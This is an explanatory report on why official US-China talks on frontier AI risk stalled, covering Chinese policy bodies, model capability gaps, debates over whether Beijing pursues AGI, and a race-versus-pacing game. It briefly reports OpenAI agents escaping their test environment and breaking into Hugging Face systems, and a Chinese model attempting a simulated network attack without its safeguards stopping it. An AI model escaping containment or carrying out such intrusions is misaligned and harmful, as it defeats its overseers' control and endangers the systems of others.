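# Chinese officials and frontier AI risk: why talks with the United States stalled and what could change Beijing's stance

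## What China has been absent from, and what it has not

China and the United States are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments held no formal talks about its dangers between May 2024 and 2026, and many people in the West concluded that Beijing did not take those dangers seriously. China is usually described as "absent", but that is now only partly true. In 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times, agreed to reopen official talks on AI, and in September agreed on an incident channel for the two governments to tell each other about dangerous AI events. It is still unclear how serious the new engagement is, and much of the answer depends on why the earlier talks lapsed.

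### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first place in October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability from the research group Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The same model can write software, explain a biology paper and find a security hole in a website, so a government cannot easily remove the dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones.

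Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems. The clearest example is someone using a model to build a biological weapon they could not have built alone. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists this and attacks on infrastructure among the risks that concern both countries.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a small-scale example from July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The defenders contained the intrusion with help from a Chinese model, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). A full loss of control would be a similar event that nobody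 could contain. Chinese texts use the phrase more broadly, for many sorts of AI accident and disorder, so a Chinese official who warns of "loss of control" may not mean a machine that resists being switched off.

Diplomats also distinguish talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments and can commit them. In Track 2 talks, scientists, retired officials and think-tank researchers meet without that authority. They can speak more freely, and some of them advise the officials who have it.

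### What stopped, and what did not

"Absent" here refers to official (Track 1) talks between China and the United States. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but held no second round. On 3 September 2026, Xiao, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called it "remarkable" that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI.

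Other contacts continued. Xiao points to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, and to a growing number of other Track 2 exchanges, but adds that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. China also signed the declaration of the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and has since set up its own bodies, including the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

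Washington also helped keep the official channel closed. After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration was lukewarm about restarting the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and the two governments' bargaining over AI centered on chips and computing power. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Zhao Hai, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for the Track 1 dialogue to resume at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. One academic's appeal does not show that China's leaders were eager to talk. But a bilateral meeting needs two willing governments, so the gap in talks is by itself weak evidence of what those leaders think about the risks.

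The main dates are these:

- 1–2 November 2023: China and the United States both sign the declaration of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England.
- 14 May 2024: the two governments hold their first dialogue on AI, in Geneva, and issue no joint statement.
- 16 November 2024: President Joe Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
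- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits Beijing, where he and Xi agree to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi, meeting in Washington, agree on the incident channel and schedule an AI dialogue for November.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agree that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

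The nuclear statement came out of a summit between the two leaders during the two-year gap, and no further round of AI talks followed it. On 24 September 2026, some 28 months after Geneva, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had unexpectedly returned to the subject during a negotiation about tariffs.

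The November entry needs more caution than the others because it rests on remarks by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. No written statement from the talks included the point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In a more general version from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

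"SI" in American statements stands for superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond human ability. Since the September summit, however, the White House has used it for AI in general because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". He told reporters that it "means it's fake", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An American text about "SI" may therefore be about today's chatbots.

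### Who shapes AI policy in Beijing

The Communist Party's top leadership, headed by Xi, sets the direction of AI policy. Several agencies under the leadership share responsibility for it, and their interests differ.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, appears to coordinate AI policy. China's leaders gave it that role, probably in the second half of 2023, according to Sheehan in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. After ChatGPT arrived, they wanted an agency that would weigh control against development, rather than continue leaving AI mainly to a content regulator. Sheehan guesses that the commission leads a small committee of several agencies instead of doing the work itself, but he does not know, and he warns that his account of the bureaucracy comes partly from hearsay.

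The content regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the Chinese internet. Between 2021 and 2023 it issued the most forceful AI rules, which covered recommendation algorithms and synthetic images, audio and text. It then greatly softened its draft rules for generative AI. Sheehan connects this with a shift in the leadership's priority from control to catching up with the United States. The Ministry of Science and Technology gave AI policy its first push with the 2017 national development plan and later pressed for committees to review the ethics of AI research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry that has to carry out the plans.

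Two more ministries deal with the United States. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side in Geneva through its department for North America and Oceania, and the planning commission, the internet regulator and the science and industry ministries sent people to support it. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Geopolitechs infers from the Chinese line-up that Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the wider relationship. The Commerce Ministry runs the trade consultations in which AI came up in September 2026, and it also answers American threats of sanctions. Readers therefore have to check whether a Chinese position on AI risk comes from a diplomat, a trade negotiator, a planner or an internet regulator.

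The advisers around these agencies include Tsinghua's security center, where Xiao works, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several such views and cautions that they shape the domestic debate but do not state official policy. Company founders have also begun to speak up. Xiao names Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, who have both talked publicly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. She sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and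 specialist groups have much of the knowledge about frontier risks while governments have the power to act on it.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The newest estimate of the lag behind proprietary models is about three months, and most others range from six to eight. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, took to match the scores of proprietary models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177.

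That comparison sets open models against closed ones, so it tracks the national gap only because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. The 93-day figure is also lower than any in the longer record. Epoch AI found, in data that run to December 2025, that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, never by less than four and at one point by 14. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Barry calculated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro may mark a real narrowing, but one release on one measure is not enough to settle that.

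Public release dates probably understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason. Trump claimed a much larger lead in September, telling reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Only the widest gap in Epoch AI's record comes close to that.

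Some analysts express the gap as a difference in test scores, which makes it look tiny. Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models only 3% behind on a test called LiveBench, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points, and a model from the American company Anthropic scored 83.4. Such a percentage does not convert into months, and it depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Harder tests can show a wider gap. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its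 own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

The gap could grow to nine months, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Ahmed cites American export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers have little spare capacity to make up for either, since the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

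A model some months behind the frontier can still do damage. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the test does not show that the model could breach a well-defended company. But Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model within days of the test, so Chinese officials have dangerous capabilities to deal with at home, whatever American laboratories do.

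### Four explanations

Four explanations compete to account for China's absence from the official talks, and more than one of them could be true:

1. Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a tool for industry and growth, and so give catastrophic risk little attention.
2. The race gives neither government a reason to slow down, because each expects the other to use any pause to get ahead.
3. Western governments left China out of the groups in which they discuss AI safety, and China has done its work on the subject elsewhere.
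4. Beijing uses safety talks to win concessions, above all on export controls, and holds back when it has nothing to gain.

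## The view that Chinese leaders see AI as an industrial tool

Much of the Western safety debate assumes that companies will soon build AGI, and perhaps superintelligence not long after. If China's leaders do not share that assumption, they have little reason to negotiate about such systems, which would largely explain their absence from talks. According to this argument, they treat AI as one of several technologies that will modernize the economy, and most of their influential advisers doubt that AGI is near.

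Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued for the first two steps in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that the real race was among American companies. They also saw no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American crash program to build the atomic bomb.

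### What the national plans contain

The best evidence for the first step is the "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued in late August. The plan covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. The uses it lists range from crop breeding to elder care to the handling of public tenders. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. These targets concern how widely people use AI, and none of them sets a level of ability for the models to reach.

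The term AGI does not appear in the plan. A short passage near the end covers safety problems such as opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias, and includes an instruction to set up monitoring and emergency response. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) compares AI Plus to the "Internet Plus" initiative of 2015, which similarly spread online services through the economy. Chan points out that nobody "won" the internet and that the aim was to get the most out of it over many years.

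China released its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026, around the Two Sessions, the annual meetings of its legislature and main political advisory body. The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). AGI appears once. The government says it will encourage work on AI agents, robots and related technologies, and "explore" paths toward AGI. An online commentary, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, complains that the reference to AGI takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

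The government work report, which the premier presents at the same meetings to set out the coming year's tasks, did not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, argues from the two documents that Chinese leaders considered AGI worth including among the aims for 2030 but not pressing enough for the 2026 task list.

The Five-Year Plan also weakens part of the first step. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a skeptic, concluded that AI was one priority among many. A year later, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that AI had become "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan called it "far and away the technology they care the most about". He still holds that Xi values AI because it helps a great many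 industries, and that China's leaders, unlike Americans, do not judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer. So AI is no longer just one priority among many, but the leaders' stated reasons for wanting it are still largely industrial.

### A phrase with two translations

The importance of the half-sentence on AGI depends partly on the translation of the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It can mean AGI in the Western sense or merely "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks instead of one.

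Chan prefers the modest reading of the phrase. The Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, used it after a meeting in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The Party newspaper *People's Daily* then explained it by contrasting general AI with specialized AI that can do only one job. In China's system such articles often clarify what the leaders meant, and the skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate takes this one as proof that nobody at the top was thinking about machines smarter than people. In the passage Chan quotes, however, general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can draw inferences as a human does, which is close to the usual Western definition of AGI.

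William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University take the opposite view. They told Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. This is good evidence about researchers but weaker evidence about planners, who may borrow a fashionable term without sharing the expectations that go with it.

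The choice of translation also affects when Chinese national policy first mentioned AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to do so. But the same Chinese phrase appears once in the national AI plan of 2017, in a line about mathematical models and theories. Even if the phrase is translated as "AGI", the sentence in the Five-Year Plan only encourages research and sets no date.

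### What the doubters doubt

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that most influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate step toward AGI. The evidence from individual leaders and scientists is more mixed.

Some of the evidence for this view is indirect. Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Helen Toner of Georgetown University wrote that the official account differed little from earlier ones and did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even generative AI. She added that the scientist who lectured the leaders specialized in computer vision, an older branch of the field. Toner allowed that the leaders might think differently in private. Their silence about AGI also did not mean they were unconcerned, since Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks at the same session.

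Song-Chun Zhu's views only partly support the skeptics, because he doubts how companies are pursuing AGI but not the goal itself. He complains that most people in companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money and attract attention, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. Yet he heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which aims to build AGI with backing from the city government and the science ministry. His own approach is to raise a simulated child, Tong Tong, who started in one small room with toys and has since moved on to an apartment, a kindergarten and a town.

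Other Chinese scientists share some of this outlook. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, from robots that learn in the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden takeoff in which software improves itself. Qian suspects that people in each country imagine the route that suits its resources, since China has a strong robotics industry but too few chips.

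Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi on AI and directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, is hard to class as a skeptic. In February 2025 he wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026 he rejected American calls for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development, and said "Development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he added that governments should restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, so he evidently thinks someone could build such a system.

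Some Chinese doubt about frontier AI risk comes from trailing the United States. Eric Xu of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, argued in September 2026 that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report and should therefore build faster, according to Stan (2026), in *'Speed up their pace'*. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports a similar account from engineers at Chinese laboratories, to whom an existential threat seems remote because they trail the Americans by months or more. If Chinese models are only some months behind, their makers should encounter the same risks some months later, and this doubt should not last long.

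### The case that AGI is already central

The fullest argument against the industrial view is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). It argues that the Party wants both breakthroughs in general models and their wide use, because each helps the other. In its view, wide use brings growth and public support, while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. That part of the argument is sound. In AI Plus, the State Council set adoption targets and also called for new model architectures and very large computing clusters.

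Local governments have also promoted AGI. The city of Beijing founded Zhu's institute in 2020 and published measures on AGI in 2023, Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan, and Shanghai launched its own program in April 2025. But Chan finds that local documents use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably and offer the same support for computing power, data and applications under either name. The industry ministry once ran a funding round that included AGI, and the projects aimed at data centers with 1,024 AI chips, according to ChinaTalk. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000.

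The weakest part of the Jamestown Foundation's argument is its reading of AI Plus. The plan never mentions AGI, but the foundation finds "AGI-linked targets" in it by counting agents and large models as early forms of AGI. That standard is too broad, because it would mean that every government that promotes chatbots is pursuing AGI.

Company leaders talk about AGI far more explicitly than officials do. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was a certainty and only a starting point, and that AI would go on to become superintelligence able to improve itself. He used the Chinese term for AGI and defined it as human-level general ability, so the translation is not in doubt. Alibaba had already promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years on computing infrastructure.

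DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "Our destination is AGI", and in 2026 he told investors in more detail how he expects AI to develop. According to iFeng's account of the leaked remarks, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), Liang expects AI agents to be followed by models that keep learning as they work, then by AI that improves itself and helps people to design better AI, and finally by robots. He calls this a "gradual singularity", and DeepSeek has given up video generation and other popular products to concentrate on it. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he also told the investors that AGI comes before profit and that computing power is the company's biggest constraint.

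ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* judges Liang sincere, and therefore unusual among China's technology elite. But he is not alone. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the firm would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, according to Mint. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese firms believe in AGI and self-improvement more than most observers think, though he called himself an outlier for saying so.

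The founders have access to the state, but it is harder to tell whether they have persuaded it. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, and Li met Yan Junjie of MiniMax, another company that aims at AGI, in early 2026. The skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate notes that Liang and Li reportedly discussed the 2025 work report, but the finished text promised AI Plus, wider use of large models, and phones and computers with AI in them. At Xi's meeting, the best seats went to hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD. An invitation shows that the leadership values a company, but it may have little to do with the founder's beliefs.

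Chan proposes judging Beijing's intentions by its actions. A government racing to build AGI would have imported as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get, combined scattered computing power into one national system, and kept its best models secret. In February 2026, Beijing was instead rationing chip imports to protect domestic chipmakers, leaving data centers with Alibaba and Tencent, and promoting open-weight models. This is strong evidence against a crash program but weaker evidence against a slower one, because a government that hoped to reach AGI in ten or fifteen years, on Chinese chips, might act the same way.

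### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that "Beijing doesn't believe in AGI" can mean at least three things: that Chinese leaders see AI as a curiosity, that they see it as an important but ordinary technology, or that they think AGI is possible but distant.

China's government mentions AI 52 times in a five-year plan and has given its economic planning agency the job of spreading AI through the whole country. Nothing in the record supports the idea that Chinese leaders see AI as a curiosity.

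There is better evidence that Beijing sees AI as important but ordinary. Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI told AFP that Beijing sees it as "something closer to electricity or the automobile" (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*). AI Plus largely fits that description, though electricity was not ordinary in its early decades either. Official language also goes further than "ordinary" suggests. The State Council expects AI to reshape how people produce and live and to bring "revolutionary leaps" in productive forces. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati concludes that Beijing considers AI unlike any other general-purpose technology.

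"Possible but distant" fits the Five-Year Plan best, and it also fits Zhu and many of the scientists Qian describes. But "possible" has firmer support than "distant". No national plan contains a date for AGI. Readers infer "distant" from how briefly the plan mentions AGI, its absence from the yearly work report and the lack of a crash program. Much of this evidence also dates from before the summer of 2026, and views have moved since, so the documents of 2025 don't prove what Beijing believes now. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

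### Why doubters might still negotiate

The third step does not follow from the other two. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue firmly that China is not racing to AGI, and they also write in The Wire China that it has "a strong appetite for cooperation on risks". These positions are consistent, because governments can see a technology as an industrial tool and still make agreements about it, as they do with cars and aircraft.

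Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, for example, told the Hong Kong forum that AI is an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and that its pace should depend on evidence and markets. But he also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and cited civil aviation as a model for combining strict rules with steady innovation. He wants Beijing and Washington to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report, so that the incident channel can start working.

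Cyberattacks give officials a reason to worry about AI even if they think AGI is a fantasy. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. At about the same time, a small team of programmers in California said it had used AI to build a "worm", a program that spreads by itself, that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, the app people in China use for much of daily life. Kevin Xu, a technology investor, told AFP that attacks by AI agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns. Biological weapons are a similar risk, since a model could help someone make one without matching people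 at most other tasks.

The timing also weakens the argument. According to Toner, the leaders' public language about AI changed little between 2018 and April 2025. Yet Chinese officials went to Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI with the Americans. Doubt about AGI did not prevent that meeting, so it is a poor explanation for why no second one followed.

Doubt about AGI helps explain which proposals Beijing turns down. Pacing AI development means giving up growth now to avoid a danger from machines that do not yet exist, and someone who expects AI to provide useful tools for decades will see mostly the lost growth. A channel for reporting incidents requires far less sacrifice and is useful even if AGI never comes. But even when Beijing believes a danger is real, it does not always respond with talks. Mint reports that Chinese officials were alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, which finds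 security flaws automatically, and that they pushed domestic companies to match it.

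## The view that the race makes both sides unwilling to slow down

The Chinese officials who reacted to Mythos by pushing their own companies to match it may have understood the danger well. A government can believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still refuse to slow down because it expects its rival to keep going. If it slowed down alone, it would face the same danger and also fall behind. If leaders in Washington and Beijing reason this way, their refusal to slow down is weak evidence of how seriously either side takes the risk.

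Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. That may be too pessimistic, because if leaders rate the danger highly enough, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. What each would then need is assurance that the other will hold back. A small game shows where one situation turns into the other.

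### An illustrative game

The payoffs in this example are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Two governments each choose whether to pace AI development or race. If both pace, each gets a benefit of 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lasting lead and each gets 4.

A catastrophe would lower each side's result by 100, whoever caused it. The probability of catastrophe is p if one side races, q if both race and, by assumption, zero if both pace. Each side's expected result is its benefit minus 100 times that probability.

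| One side's choice | The other's choice | Benefit alone | p = 3%, q = 5% | p = 6%, q = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pace | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Race | Pace | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Pace | Race | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Race | Race | 4 | −1 | −4 |

At p = 3% and q = 5%, racing is best whatever the other side does. Against a side that paces, racing yields 7 and pacing yields 6. Against a side that races, racing yields −1 and pacing yields −3. So both sides race and get −1 each, although they would get 6 each if both paced. This holds even if both governments know that racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe.

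At p = 6% and q = 8%, a government's best choice depends on what the other side does. If the other side paces, pacing scores 6 and racing scores 4. If the other side races, racing scores −4 and pacing scores −6. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, a government should pace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. At p = 8% and q = 10%, a one-in-three chance would be enough. Belief in the risk therefore makes restraint easier, but it may not be enough for a government that strongly distrusts its rival.

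If the other side paces, racing is the better choice as long as 10 − 100p is greater than 6, which means p is below 4%. If the other side races, racing too is the better choice as long as the second racer adds less than four percentage points to the risk. A government that thinks its rival has already created most of the danger will expect its own restraint to add little safety.

However, China and the United States do not start from the same position. If both slow down equally, the leader tends to stay ahead, so mutual pacing may be worth less to the side that is behind. Suppose mutual pacing is worth 3 to that side. That side will then race against a pacing rival until p exceeds 7%. At p = 6%, it gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pacing, so it races, and at q = 8% the leader races too. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree exactly on the size of the danger and still disagree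 about whether to slow down.

Researchers have built fuller versions of this game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, and includes the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about the technology. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with the same four factors has four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard speeds up to take advantage. The simple game can also produce the last outcome. At p = 6% and q = 11%, the leader does better by pacing whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does better by racing past it.

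*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AGI as close to winner-takes-all. The first side to deploy it gets nearly all the benefit if the system is aligned, meaning it does what its makers intend, but a misaligned system is a disaster for everyone. A side that waits therefore gives up that benefit and still faces disaster if its rival deploys a misaligned system.

Each side's assurance that the other will keep an agreement depends heavily on how soon it would notice cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a government that breaks an agreement. If its rival detects the breach quickly, the government has only about an even chance of winning the race that follows. With a long undetected head start, its odds are much better. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement and losing is worth nothing,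 an even chance of winning is worth no more than keeping the agreement, and the risk of catastrophe makes cheating worth even less.

### What the two governments have said

"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said at a public event on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He still seems to believe that at least part of the danger is real. He worried that AI-led cyberattacks could wreak havoc on American banks, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. His position fits the assurance game fairly well, because he sees a risk but does not trust Beijing to hold back.

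The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw some hope in this because a Chinese offer to cooperate might change his mind. It conceded that the offer might change nothing, and urged the American negotiators to ask Beijing directly whether it was open to pacing.

Bessent has also warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. Someone who believes this sees a bigger prize for racing alone. If that prize were 14 instead of 10, racing against a side that paces would remain the better choice until p reached 8%, twice the original threshold.

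Trump fits this explanation less well. In a CBS interview in November, he said that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the country in "a deep second position", and added that "China has no guardrails". AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) notes that Beijing has complex rules on the use of AI, and that some Chinese companies deliberately limit their models' hacking abilities. Trump's fear of second place is the race argument, but in September he had also dismissed the idea of robots or AI taking over, saying "The whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. A president who thinks the risk is close to zero has little reason to slow down even if China agrees to do the same, so mistrust of Beijing can't fully explain his refusal.

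It is unclear whether the most quoted Chinese statement rejects a slowdown. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Two days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to a question about it by criticizing "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Business Times took this as a dismissal of slowing down. But Amodei had also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and had asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and Guo did not say which part he was criticizing. Guo also called for all parties to promote AI's development together, in line with the ministry's earlier position. In June, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said that AI should not become an "arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena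 of confrontation* (2026).

The ministry's remark is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would answer a proposal for pacing without chip restrictions. Gao Wen's "Development is paramount" is a clearer rejection, though Gao is a scientist and does not speak for the government.

Employees of American AI companies have described the incentive problem more exactly than either government. They published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day. The employees warned that AI companies might soon automate so much of their own research that progress would outrun human understanding. They wrote that each "company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (text reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier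 Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. This request for assurance makes sense only if enough of the players would use the tools. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the Trump administration "flatly rejected" the industry's calls to slow down, citing the race with China.

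### Why restraint looks like containment to Beijing

In the game, a side that is behind needs more persuading to slow down. American policy gives China further reasons for suspicion, because the Americans who want to slow AI down often also want to hold China back.

Amodei is the best-known example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. The state-run newspaper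 Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The New Indian Express, which has no stake in the dispute, also pointed out that Amodei wanted the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

Other American proposals share this combination. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, plans for possible pacing and also recommends extending the American lead to buy time for managing risks and gain leverage in negotiations. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

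The American lead is largest in computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates from past trends that this 16-fold advantage alone should put the top American companies about 13 months ahead. The measured gap has averaged only about seven months. The institute attributes most of the difference to distillation, which it thinks has shortened China's lag by about 6.5 months. The evidence for that figure is thin, and other estimates vary considerably. But if it is roughly right, the American government could nearly double China's lag by stopping distillation completely, even without any improvement in American models.

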